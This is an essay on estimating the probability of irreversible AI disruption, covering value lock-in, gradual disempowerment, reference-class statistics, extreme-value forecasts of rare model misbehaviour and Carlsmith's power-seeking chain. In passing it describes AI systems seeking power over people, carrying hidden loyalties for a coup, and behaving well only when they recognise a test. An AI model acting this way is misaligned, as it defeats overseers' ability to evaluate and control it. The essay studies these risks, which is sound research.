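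A coup could bring such a regime to power but would not make it permanent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not predict that anyone will do this, only that it would be possible.

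The argument begins with the possibility of storing an institution's values in an AGI. A written constitution depends on judges and officials whose views change over generations. An AGI that understood the founders' goals could be saved as a file, and the institution could run a fresh copy whenever it needed a ruling. If the systems in daily use began to drift from those goals, the institution could compare them with the original and replace them.

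Error correction would protect the file. Suppose each stored bit has a 0.1% chance of flipping in a year, and the institution keeps 21 copies. Once a year it compares the copies and resets each bit to the majority value. A bit is lost only if it flips in at least 11 copies in the same year, which has a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸. For a file of a trillion bits, the chance of any lasting error in a million years is less than one in a billion.

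The institution would also need no serious rivals. With overwhelming economic and military power, and AI police and soldiers that shared its goals, it could suppress rebellion and deter attack. It could store copies far apart so that no single natural disaster could destroy them all.

The storage argument is the most convincing of the three, although the calculation assumes that copies fail independently. Comparing copies cannot reveal a flaw in the original, and an institution that faithfully preserved a foolish goal might destroy itself. Preserving values also does not settle how they apply to events the founders never imagined. Two exact copies given different information could reach opposite conclusions and lead rival factions.

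Even a very small remaining risk matters over millions of years. For an institution to have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, its chance of ending from any cause would have to average less than one in 1.4 million per year. Nobody has shown that any institution can meet this standard, and reliable data storage would not be enough to show it. Lasting a century is much easier. A regime with a 0.1% chance of ending each year would have a 90% chance of lasting that long. A forecaster can therefore doubt that a regime would last millions of years and still worry that one could outlive everyone now alive.

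Of the conditions for permanent control, the absence of rivals seems the hardest to meet. A regime that controlled one country would still face foreign competitors, so lasting global control would require either conquest or an agreement among the major powers. The regime's founders would also have to align the AI well enough that it reliably pursued their goals. If they failed, they might lose power, but an AI system that took it could use the same methods to preserve its own goals. Forecasts of democratic backsliding concern a much less permanent outcome, since voters have sometimes reversed it.

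### Losing the skills to take over

People could also become unable to manage without AI even if nobody seizes power. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers have less reason to invest in learning a task once they expect AI to take it over. Experienced staff retire, and eventually nobody can do the work without AI. If the AI then fails, people have to relearn the work before their supplies run out.

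A gradual loss of skilled workers can change the outcome of a sudden shock. Suppose a region has 400 operators who can restart its power grid manually. The job takes 8,000 person-days, so they would finish in 20 days, and the region has enough food and water for 30. Then AI takes over running the grid, and the grid company stops recruiting operators. If their ages are spread evenly across a 40-year career, ten retire each year. After 20 years, the remaining 200 would need 40 days to restart the grid, and supplies would run out ten days before they finished. The region would have lost the ability to restart the grid in time after about 13 years, when the number of operators fell below 267. Nobody would have noticed, because the electricity supply seemed as reliable as ever.

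A blackout that people could once have repaired would now cause a famine. Rehiring those people then would not help in time, much as reducing the fertiliser did not clear the murky lake.

The least plausible assumption in this route is that no help would come from elsewhere. A neighbouring region could send operators, retired staff could return, and manuals could speed up training. All of this is less likely if many regions run their grids on the same AI model and it fails everywhere at once. The company could also find the problem cheaply with a yearly drill.

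### Sudden and gradual routes

Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis is the familiar picture of an abrupt, overwhelming event. In the alternative accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The trigger can be modest because the earlier damage has left society without the means to contain it.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have destroyed trust in public information. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people cannot coordinate repairs because they no longer believe official announcements. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

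Each step in the scenario makes the next more plausible, but the scenario explains a severe disaster better than a permanent one. It ends with wars and broken infrastructure, and Europe and Japan recovered from both after 1945. It doesn't explain why nobody would rebuild after the fighting stopped.

Erosion can leave the probability of a shock unchanged while raising the other two factors in the product from the first section. If it tripled both, an irreversible outcome would become nine times as likely. A forecaster who watched only for dangerous new AI abilities would miss the increase.

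Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Firms needed workers, who then had money to spend as customers. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. Governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions can keep running but gradually stop serving human interests, even without a sudden triggering event. States that rely on oil revenue offer a partial precedent, because they depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

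The paper distinguishes two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say over what the economy produces or the state does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food and energy because AI systems outbid them. Rapid growth could hide relative disempowerment until it became absolute. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* models a similar path, in which displaced workers can no longer afford necessities. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society uses AI and meeting people's needs directly.

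Kulveit and colleagues call the result "effectively irreversible" because people would lose the tools they normally use to reverse bad policies. For example, strikes do not hurt firms that employ no one. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

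The weakest assumption is that people would not organise while they still had leverage. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and leave out the opposition and conflict that might slow or reverse it. Kulveit et al. do discuss resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture against it. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict but does not show who would win. Jedlička also warns that fear of advanced AI could itself cause sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives, so public resistance could turn a gradual disruption into a sudden one.

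### Would there be time to correct mistakes?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades, because a new method has to become a useful product and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and jobs around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about the current pace of adoption.

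Slow adoption is consistent with the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a gradual process. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how people will use the time. Narayanan and Kapoor think many jobs will shift to supervising AI, because poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be profitable. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close supervision to lose to competitors that don't.

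Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a strong safety culture and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They acknowledge that social media turned out differently, because the harms were hard to trace to a product and regulators acted slowly. Gradual disempowerment looks more like social media, since nobody can trace a citizen's loss of influence to one faulty system.

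Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm while keeping its essential functions. The policy includes early warning systems, stronger defences for infrastructure and a wide distribution of power, so that no single failure disables the whole system. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes, because institutions will have to react to effects that nobody can foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor take accumulative risks very seriously but think these risks are unlikely to become existential.

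The argument from slow adoption has limits when applied to a tail risk. *AI as Normal Technology* describes what Kapoor and Narayanan consider the median outcome and leaves out military AI, which is central to the durable-regime route. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they concede that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI and that the government's record on resilience has been "underwhelming". *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to the original essay, accepts its points about slow adoption but argues that the essay understates AI's impact. Slow adoption therefore offers more reassurance about lost skills and gradual disempowerment than about a cyberattack or a coup.

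Evidence could help resolve some of this disagreement. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Narayanan and Kapoor call the speed of adoption a key metric. The table lists other observations that would help show which view is right.

| Observation | Evidence for lasting loss | Evidence for recovery |
|---|---|---|
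| Labour's share of income | Falls steadily as AI's share grows | Holds up as people move into new work |
| Competition between firms | Firms that drop human checks win customers | Firms that keep human checks make fewer costly errors and grow |
| Adoption in hospitals, power grids and armies | Takes a year or two, with little testing | Takes decades, with controls at each stage |
| Attempts to withdraw a harmful system | Governments try and fail, or find they cannot afford to | Governments replace it without serious disruption |
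| Drills without AI | Staff need longer each year | Staff restore service well before supplies run out |

These observations would reveal little about a hidden loyalty, which might show no sign until the day of a coup. *Here Are The Pathways* recommends audits for such loyalties. A clean result would be reassuring only if the auditors had already shown they could find loyalties planted as a test.

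## Can past events and smaller failures supply a probability?

Adoption figures and drills will take years to accumulate. Forecasters who need a probability sooner usually look at how long the world has gone without the event, or at how often milder versions of it have occurred.

### Events that have never happened

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance of an event from a record of past trials and nothing else. His rule of succession gives an answer even when the record contains no events. After n years without one, the chance of at least one in the next m years is

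m/(n + m + 1)

The rule assumes that the event has the same unknown probability p every year, and that the forecaster starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over those values, the chance of n years without the event is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m such years is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m years pass without the event once n already have, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the rule's probability that the event happens at least once in those m years.

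Electronic computers are about 80 years old and have never caused an irreversible collapse. For the 24 years to the end of 2050, Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a probability of 24/105, or about 23%. The human species is about 300,000 years old and has never suffered such a collapse from any cause. Applying the rule to that longer record gives 24/300,025, or about 0.008%. Both calculations are correct, but their results differ by a factor of nearly 3,000.

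| Where the record starts | Years without the event | Chance in the next 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| The human species | 300,000 | 0.008% |
| Steam-powered industry | 250 | 8.7% |
| Electronic computers | 80 | 23% |
| The Transformer (2017) | 9 | 71% |
| AI able to cause such a collapse, if none exists yet | 0 | 96% |

This is the reference class problem, in which the data do not settle which past cases to count. Laplace's rule assumes that every year counted carried the same risk, and no row of the table meets that condition. A computer in 1960 could not have brought down a society, so decades without a computer-driven collapse are little evidence about the systems of 2026. A forecaster who counts only the years with sufficiently capable AI may have none to count. The resulting 96% comes entirely from the rule's starting assumption that a yearly risk above 50% is as likely as one below it,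 and not from any evidence about AI.

Other starting assumptions give different estimates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had to assign rates to kinds of AI misbehaviour that never appeared in a sample. They used the statistician Harold Jeffreys's correction, which adds half an event to the count and one to the number of trials. It assumes that very low and very high probabilities are more likely than Laplace's method does. Applied to 80 years of computers, it gives about 12% for the next 24 years, which is roughly half of Laplace's figure and 11 percentage points lower. With a million conversations, the choice of method hardly matters in absolute terms, because both estimates are tiny.

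The answer also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the outcome. Suppose someone lists ten ways for computers to ruin a society, none of which has happened. The rule gives each 23%, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 93%. If the forecaster treats the whole list as a single event, the rule gives 23%. It also gives a ten-year collapse and a permanent one the same 23%, since neither has occurred.

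In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor rank events by how hard it is to estimate their probability from past cases. Coin tosses are the easiest. Car accidents come next, where the choice of data might change an insurer's estimate by 20%. Political events are much harder because they can be classified in several ways. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Human extinction through AI is harder still. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

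They are right about those two questions, but whether a disruption is irreversible also depends on others. One is whether survivors with tools and neighbours rebuild, and past disasters are reasonable evidence about that. A reference class can therefore help estimate one factor of a forecast even if no class fits the whole forecast.

### What a long record of survival shows

The record has a further defect when used to estimate the risk of extinction, because only a surviving species can examine it. If 1,000 planets each had a species like ours that faced a 1% chance of extinction every year, about seven of the species would survive for 500 years. Historians on those seven planets would find no past extinction of their species, just as historians on perfectly safe planets would. Because of this effect, called observation selection, a clean record may reflect luck rather than safety.

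Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's long survival to estimate how high the extinction rate could be from natural causes alone, such as asteroids, volcanoes and diseases, including causes that nobody has identified. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). A rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year would leave humanity a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so they consider higher rates almost impossible. A rate of 1 in 87,000 would leave a 10% chance, so they call rates above that unlikely. Counting instead from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers this second limit to 1 in 870,000.

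To allow for observation selection, they added a step that early humans had to take, such as developing science, before anyone could study the record. If that step can come by chance at any time, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, however long the step takes on average. For example, if species typically died out after 1,000 years and the step took a million years on average, the few species that took it before dying out would have done so after about 1,000 years, so their scientists would find a short history. The long history that human scientists find is hard to reconcile with such a high risk of extinction.

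The argument fails if science always takes a fixed 200,000 years to emerge, because every scientist would then find a record of survival at least that long, however great the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. Modern behaviour such as making art became widespread in Europe about 45,000 years ago, but signs of it appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, so the timing was not fixed. The limits also agree with evidence much less affected by this selection effect. Fossils suggest at most about 1.8 extinctions per million years for a typical mammal species, and the median human-like species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years.

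The study makes a strong case that nature is unlikely to end humanity this century, but its limits do not apply to AI because they cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Nuclear weapons show how quickly a new technology can raise the risk above those limits. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 would have been more than four times the study's most cautious limit on natural risk.

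Because of selection effects, we could never find human extinction in our own past, but we would know about a lesser disaster, such as AI killing a tenth of humanity in 2020. The absence of such a disaster is therefore evidence about how likely one is, but it covers only the few years in which AI might have been able to cause one.

### When one loss exceeds all the others

Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike, even at sizes for which nobody has seen an impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can model how frequency falls as size rises and extend the curve to larger ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list estimates that an asteroid at least 1 km across strikes about every 500,000 years, and one at least 5 km across every 6 million. AI has already caused many small failures, so a forecaster might hope to draw a similar curve for it.

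Averages describe some quantities well and others badly. In a crowd of 100 people, nobody weighs as much as the other 99 together, but losses from a single war, earthquake or epidemic can exceed everything before it. A distribution in which extreme values are this common has a heavy tail. The standard example is a power law, in which multiplying the size of a loss by ten always divides its frequency by the same factor.

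Suppose every incident costs at least $1 million, and the chance that one costs more than x million dollars is x^(−1.1). Half of all incidents cost less than $1.9 million, but the average cost is $11 million. About 63% of the expected cost comes from the one in 158 incidents that cost more than $100 million. A record of 100 incidents has a 53% chance of containing none that large. If it contains none, its average cost per incident is typically about $4.1 million, little more than a third of the true average.

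The losses in such a record total roughly $410 million. There is about one chance in eight that one of the next 100 incidents will alone cost more than that. An insurer that had set prices from the first 100 could therefore lose more on one incident than on all the earlier ones combined, even if the underlying danger had not changed.

Even if analysts knew that losses follow a power law, they would still have to estimate the exponent. With 100 incidents, the 95% confidence interval would typically run from about 0.88 to 1.32. Across that range, the chance that any one incident costs more than $1 trillion falls from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 80 million. If the exponent is 1 or less, the true average loss is infinite, and the average of the recorded losses tends to keep growing as the record gets longer.

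### What AI incident records contain

Drawing such a curve for AI requires data on losses, in dollars or deaths. Public databases rarely if ever give the exact cost of an incident, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a way to insure AI agents. *RiskNet* (2026) fits a power law to AI incidents, with an exponent of about 2.53, but it measures each incident by the number of news reports about it. The average incident attracted 4.87 reports, and a few attracted far more. These counts reflect what editors found interesting, so a strange chatbot reply from a famous company could easily receive more coverage than a costly fraud.

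The closest thing to severity data comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, in which a language model rates public reports of incidents from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). An incident can be rated "catastrophic" for far less harm than the death of a tenth of humanity. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 of the tracker's incidents in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 and ten were rated 5.

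This looks like a heavy tail, but the ratings cannot confirm one because they put incidents in order without measuring how far apart the levels are. A loss at level 5 might be ten times or 10,000 times as large as one at level 4, and the shape of the tail depends on that ratio. Giudici and colleagues therefore measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels instead of averaging the ratings. Environmental harm scores highest of the ten categories, but Giudici and colleagues warn that a higher score need not mean greater severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports only one incident with direct environmental damage above the negligible level, so the high score reflects how many incidents share the lowest rating.

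Trends are just as hard to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. AI may have become more dangerous, people may have used it more, or journalists may have paid more attention. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such counts reveal, using self-driving cars in California, where companies that test them must report every collision and the miles driven. The official monthly collision counts had a correlation of only 0.123 with incidents in a public database that relies mainly on press coverage, and allowing for reporting delays did not raise it much. Incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove many more miles, so incidents per mile appeared to fall, although the decline could have been due to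 chance.

Incident counts can still justify efforts to prevent common harms. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats a count as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because people consistently under-report AI harms. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* recommends caution even with the classifications, because reporting is voluntary and nobody has yet completed a systematic check of the ratings. But a lower bound on common harms provides almost no information about a disaster 1,000 times larger than any in the database.

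### Predicting the worst case from a small test

Developers can avoid some of these problems by running their own tests, because they know how many questions they asked and see every answer. But their tests are too small to reliably catch rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of a million, but it would occur about 100 times in a billion.

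Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central result is that, under fairly general conditions, the extremes of very different distributions approach one of three shapes. An engineer can therefore estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood by fitting a curve to the highest floods on record and ignoring ordinary days.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this idea to AI. A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time, but each query has an underlying probability p of producing bad behaviour, which may be small but not zero. They measured p for each query in test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries. In most experiments they calculated it from the probabilities that the model assigns to words. In others they repeated the query many times and counted how often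 the model misbehaved.

They then converted p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. If the top of the distribution has one of the three standard shapes, the Gumbel, then the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

The team fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. One query in n should exceed the score at which the share equals 1/n, so solving for that score gives a forecast of the worst query among n:

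ψ = −(log n + b)/a

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The negative natural logarithm of that chance, −log p, falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The straight line implies that it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a 4.6% chance and the worst in 100,000 a 13% chance, so a developer who had seen no bad answers in testing could still predict that users will probably see some.

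Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of queries, mostly 10,000 to 90,000 per set. They studied two kinds of behaviour, giving out harmful information and choosing multiple-choice answers that would, for example, increase the model's own power. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so that ordinary queries determined the shape of the tail. They reported errors in powers of ten, which the table converts to factors.

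| Forecast | Average error, line through top ten scores | Average error, bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: p for the worst query | 50 times | 250 times |
| Harmful information: share of queries with p above a set level | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Harmful information: chance of at least one bad answer, from 1,000 tests | 20 times | 320 times |
| Misaligned choices: p for the worst query | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
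| Misaligned choices: share of queries with p above 50% | 11 times | 13,000 times |

The method clearly beat the bell curve, so the highest scores contain information that the average ones do not. An error of a factor of 50 is small enough to distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in 1,000, but too large to choose between 1% and 10%. Forecasts of the worst query's chance of producing harmful information were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The small errors for misaligned choices are less impressive than they look, because a forecast can't be wrong by a large factor when the true probability is already close to 1.

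These extrapolations were also fairly short, to sets at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and the test queries came from the same source as the later ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, scoring each by the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true maximum was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models. The comparison used only 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used, so some of the error may come from the small sample.

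Their analysis shows two ways in which the line can be too low. If the tail is heavier than assumed, the highest scores rise faster than the line. If the test contains no examples of a rare, dangerous kind of prompt, the line describes only the common kinds, however well it fits them. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that the models' worst failures lie near the line. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model reduced the squared error by a factor of about three. However, a developer needs a large sample that already includes the rare kinds of prompt to train this way.

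### Where the small stops predicting the large

Extrapolation assumes that the system stays the same, that nobody searches for its weak points, and that large failures arise in the same way as small ones. An irreversible AI disruption would probably violate all three.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects tables of past losses to go out of date because AI systems change quickly. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to update the evidence before each release. They took real conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. Their forecasts of how often the new model would misbehave were generally within two to five times the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulated tools did not behave like the real ones. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would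 stay as common as in the previous model. But they were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Past rates are thus a good guide while little changes, but large changes matter most to a forecaster worried about rapidly improving AI.

Opponents make the problem worse because they do not pick queries at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Opponents can also keep trying. One model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 test questions when asked each one once, but to 74% of them at least once when asked each one 10,000 times. Angell and colleagues could still use extreme value theory to predict the worst case on new questions, but an attacker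 who learns from each refusal does not draw questions from a fixed set. Jones and colleagues say they did not study opponents who adapt. An AI system could be such an opponent if it recognised tests and behaved well only in them.

For a sudden, society-wide failure, the most important assumption is that small and large events have the same causes. The curve of asteroid impacts is useful because small and large asteroids obey the same physics. Most car crashes involve one or two cars, whereas a faulty update could disable every car that runs the same software. Nobody could estimate the chance of such an update from ordinary crashes, however many there were. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes the same difficulty in insuring companies that rely on a shared AI model. Insurers have few past cases from which to estimate how often such a model will fail for all those companies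 at once.

Incident data can help to estimate P(shock) and, with much more uncertainty, P(severe, given shock). They can't help to estimate P(no recovery, given severe), because society has been able to record every AI incident so far and carry on. Forecasters' only evidence for that factor comes from older disasters such as the Black Death.

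## Can the risk be calculated step by step?

A record of smaller failures cannot give a probability for the whole event, but a forecaster can divide the event into stages and use different evidence for each. For three stages A, B and C, the rule for joining them is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Each factor after the first is a conditional forecast, as in the first section's product of shock, severity and failed recovery. With a longer chain, the forecaster has to explain how each stage leads to the next, and people who disagree about the total can more easily find the step they disagree about.

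*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a chain that begins with a hazardous process involving AI. The process has serious real-world effects, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, and a catastrophe follows from which people cannot recover. Each link needs its own evidence. For example, proof that AI could cause severe disruption would support the early links but leave open whether recovery would fail. The paper gives no numbers for the links.

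### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) assigned probabilities to a chain of steps. The AI systems he considered can make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking. Carlsmith worries that power would help such systems with almost any goal. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, these systems would work against the people trying to contain them.

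Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. All the premises concern the period to 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
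| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last two premises matter most for irreversibility. Together they give a 38% chance that power-seeking that causes trillion-dollar damage ends in existential catastrophe, which is close to an estimate of P(no recovery, given severe). Carlsmith notes that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that a disaster of that size could lead to recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on some systems. But he also notes that a world that had reached this point would probably have ignored several earlier warnings. He arrived at the 38% by weighing these considerations rather than by calculating it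 from data.

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5% and thought he might add a percentage point or two for cases that did not quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He gave no new numbers for the premises with it, so readers cannot tell which ones he had revised.

He had already called the estimate unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also noted that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. The chain clearly shows one person's reasoning, but its total is no more reliable than the judgements that went into it.

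### When one step changes the odds of the next

A common mistake is to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had not happened. Suppose an AI company has five safeguards against a dangerous system, and each fails 20% of the time. Multiplying the five failure rates gives a 0.032% chance that all of them fail. But suppose one company in ten is careless and its safeguards each fail 80% of the time, while those at other companies each fail about 13% of the time. The average failure rate is still 20%, but the chance that all five safeguards fail at a randomly chosen company is 3.3%, about a hundred times higher.

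The first safeguard has a 20% chance of failing. If it fails, the company is more likely to be a careless one, so the chance that the second fails is 40%. As each safeguard fails, the chance for the next one keeps rising, to 67%, 77% and 80% for the remaining three. A forecaster who enters 20% for all five is using each safeguard's average chance of failing, but the calculation needs its chance of failing when all the earlier ones have failed.

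*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) warns readers about this mistake. It multiplies a series of conditional probabilities to reach the low figure in its title, and each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. That assumption substantially raises its estimate of the chance that companies build chip factories and power plants far faster than they do today.

Carlsmith's chain shows how an early step can affect later ones. Someone now certain of the first premise could replace its 65% with 100%, which would raise the total to 7.9%. But Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% partly because 50 years is a long time to work on alignment. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had only a few of those years. Raising that 40% to 60% for this reason would bring the total to 11.9%.

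Dependence between steps can also make a later step less likely. A trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into action, making disempowerment less likely than if the same systems had done no obvious damage. Correctly conditioning each step on the earlier ones therefore doesn't always raise the overall probability.

The number of steps can itself bias the result. If a forecaster won't go above 90% for any step, the product of five steps can't exceed about 59%, and the product of twenty can't exceed about 12%. Carlsmith tested for this by condensing his argument into three premises and giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, but this is only weak reassurance because he already knew his earlier answer and was trying to be consistent.

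Using fewer steps has the opposite danger of overlooking how many things must go wrong together. This danger is greatest for panels that estimate the chance of a global catastrophe as a single number. Carlsmith replies to critics of long chains that some events really do require many conditions.

### Routes the chain leaves out

A chain of steps gives the probability of one route to an outcome, and there may be other routes. Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He also leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives particular people too much power or misaligned systems do harm without seeking power.

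If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to the outcome is

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

Five independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total chance of 23%. If no two of them can happen together, the total is 25%. If they all depend on the same event and so happen together or not at all, it is 5%. To calculate the total, the forecaster must therefore know how the routes overlap as well as the chance of each.

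The result can also depend on whether the forecaster multiplies the conditions for disaster or the conditions for safety. If disaster requires ten things to go wrong, each with a 90% chance, its probability is about 35%, but if safety requires ten things to go right, with the same 90% for each, the probability of disaster is about 65%. Each calculation is valid if its list is correct, so the dispute is about which outcome requires every condition to be met. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* agrees that the risk by 2070 is at least 5% but calls that number "much too low".

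Some routes to irreversible disruption do not divide naturally into separate events. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as a separate chain, in which people hand over authority, lose influence and then lose any realistic way to regain it, possibly without a catastrophe. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies an engineering method designed for hazards that build up through small variations in everyday work, without a distinct failure. This method could identify a drift towards dependence that an analysis based on a chain of accidents would overlook, but estimating the probability of that drift would be harder than identifying it.

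### From a scenario to a distribution

Carlsmith relied on his own judgement for every number. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more systematic procedure, developed at SaferAI and tested mainly on cyberattacks.

They begin with scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their example categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep those that are plausible, common in past data or especially likely to change because of AI. They then divide each scenario into parameters:

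expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 groups each make two attempts a year. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each success causes $50 million of damage, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected damage would rise to $400 million a year. The chance of success is usually the hardest parameter to estimate, so Murray and colleagues divide it into further steps.

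The next step is to estimate each parameter without AI, using past attacks where possible. Comparing the estimates with this baseline shows how much of the risk AI adds. As a check, the team changed three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person in a field with many past cases. A scenario in which AI escapes human control has no comparable baseline.

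The team connects the parameters to AI using measurements of what a system can do, called capability indicators. These are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Experts consider a task of known difficulty and estimate the parameter assuming attackers have an AI system that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, so analysts can look up a new system's score and read off an estimated risk.

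The experts follow a procedure called the IDEA protocol, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Each expert first studies the question and answers it alone. The group then discusses the answers and the reasons for them. Afterwards, each expert can revise their answer, and the organisers combine the final answers. Answering alone first stops a confident speaker from setting everyone's starting point, and the discussion lets people correct misunderstandings before the final estimate.

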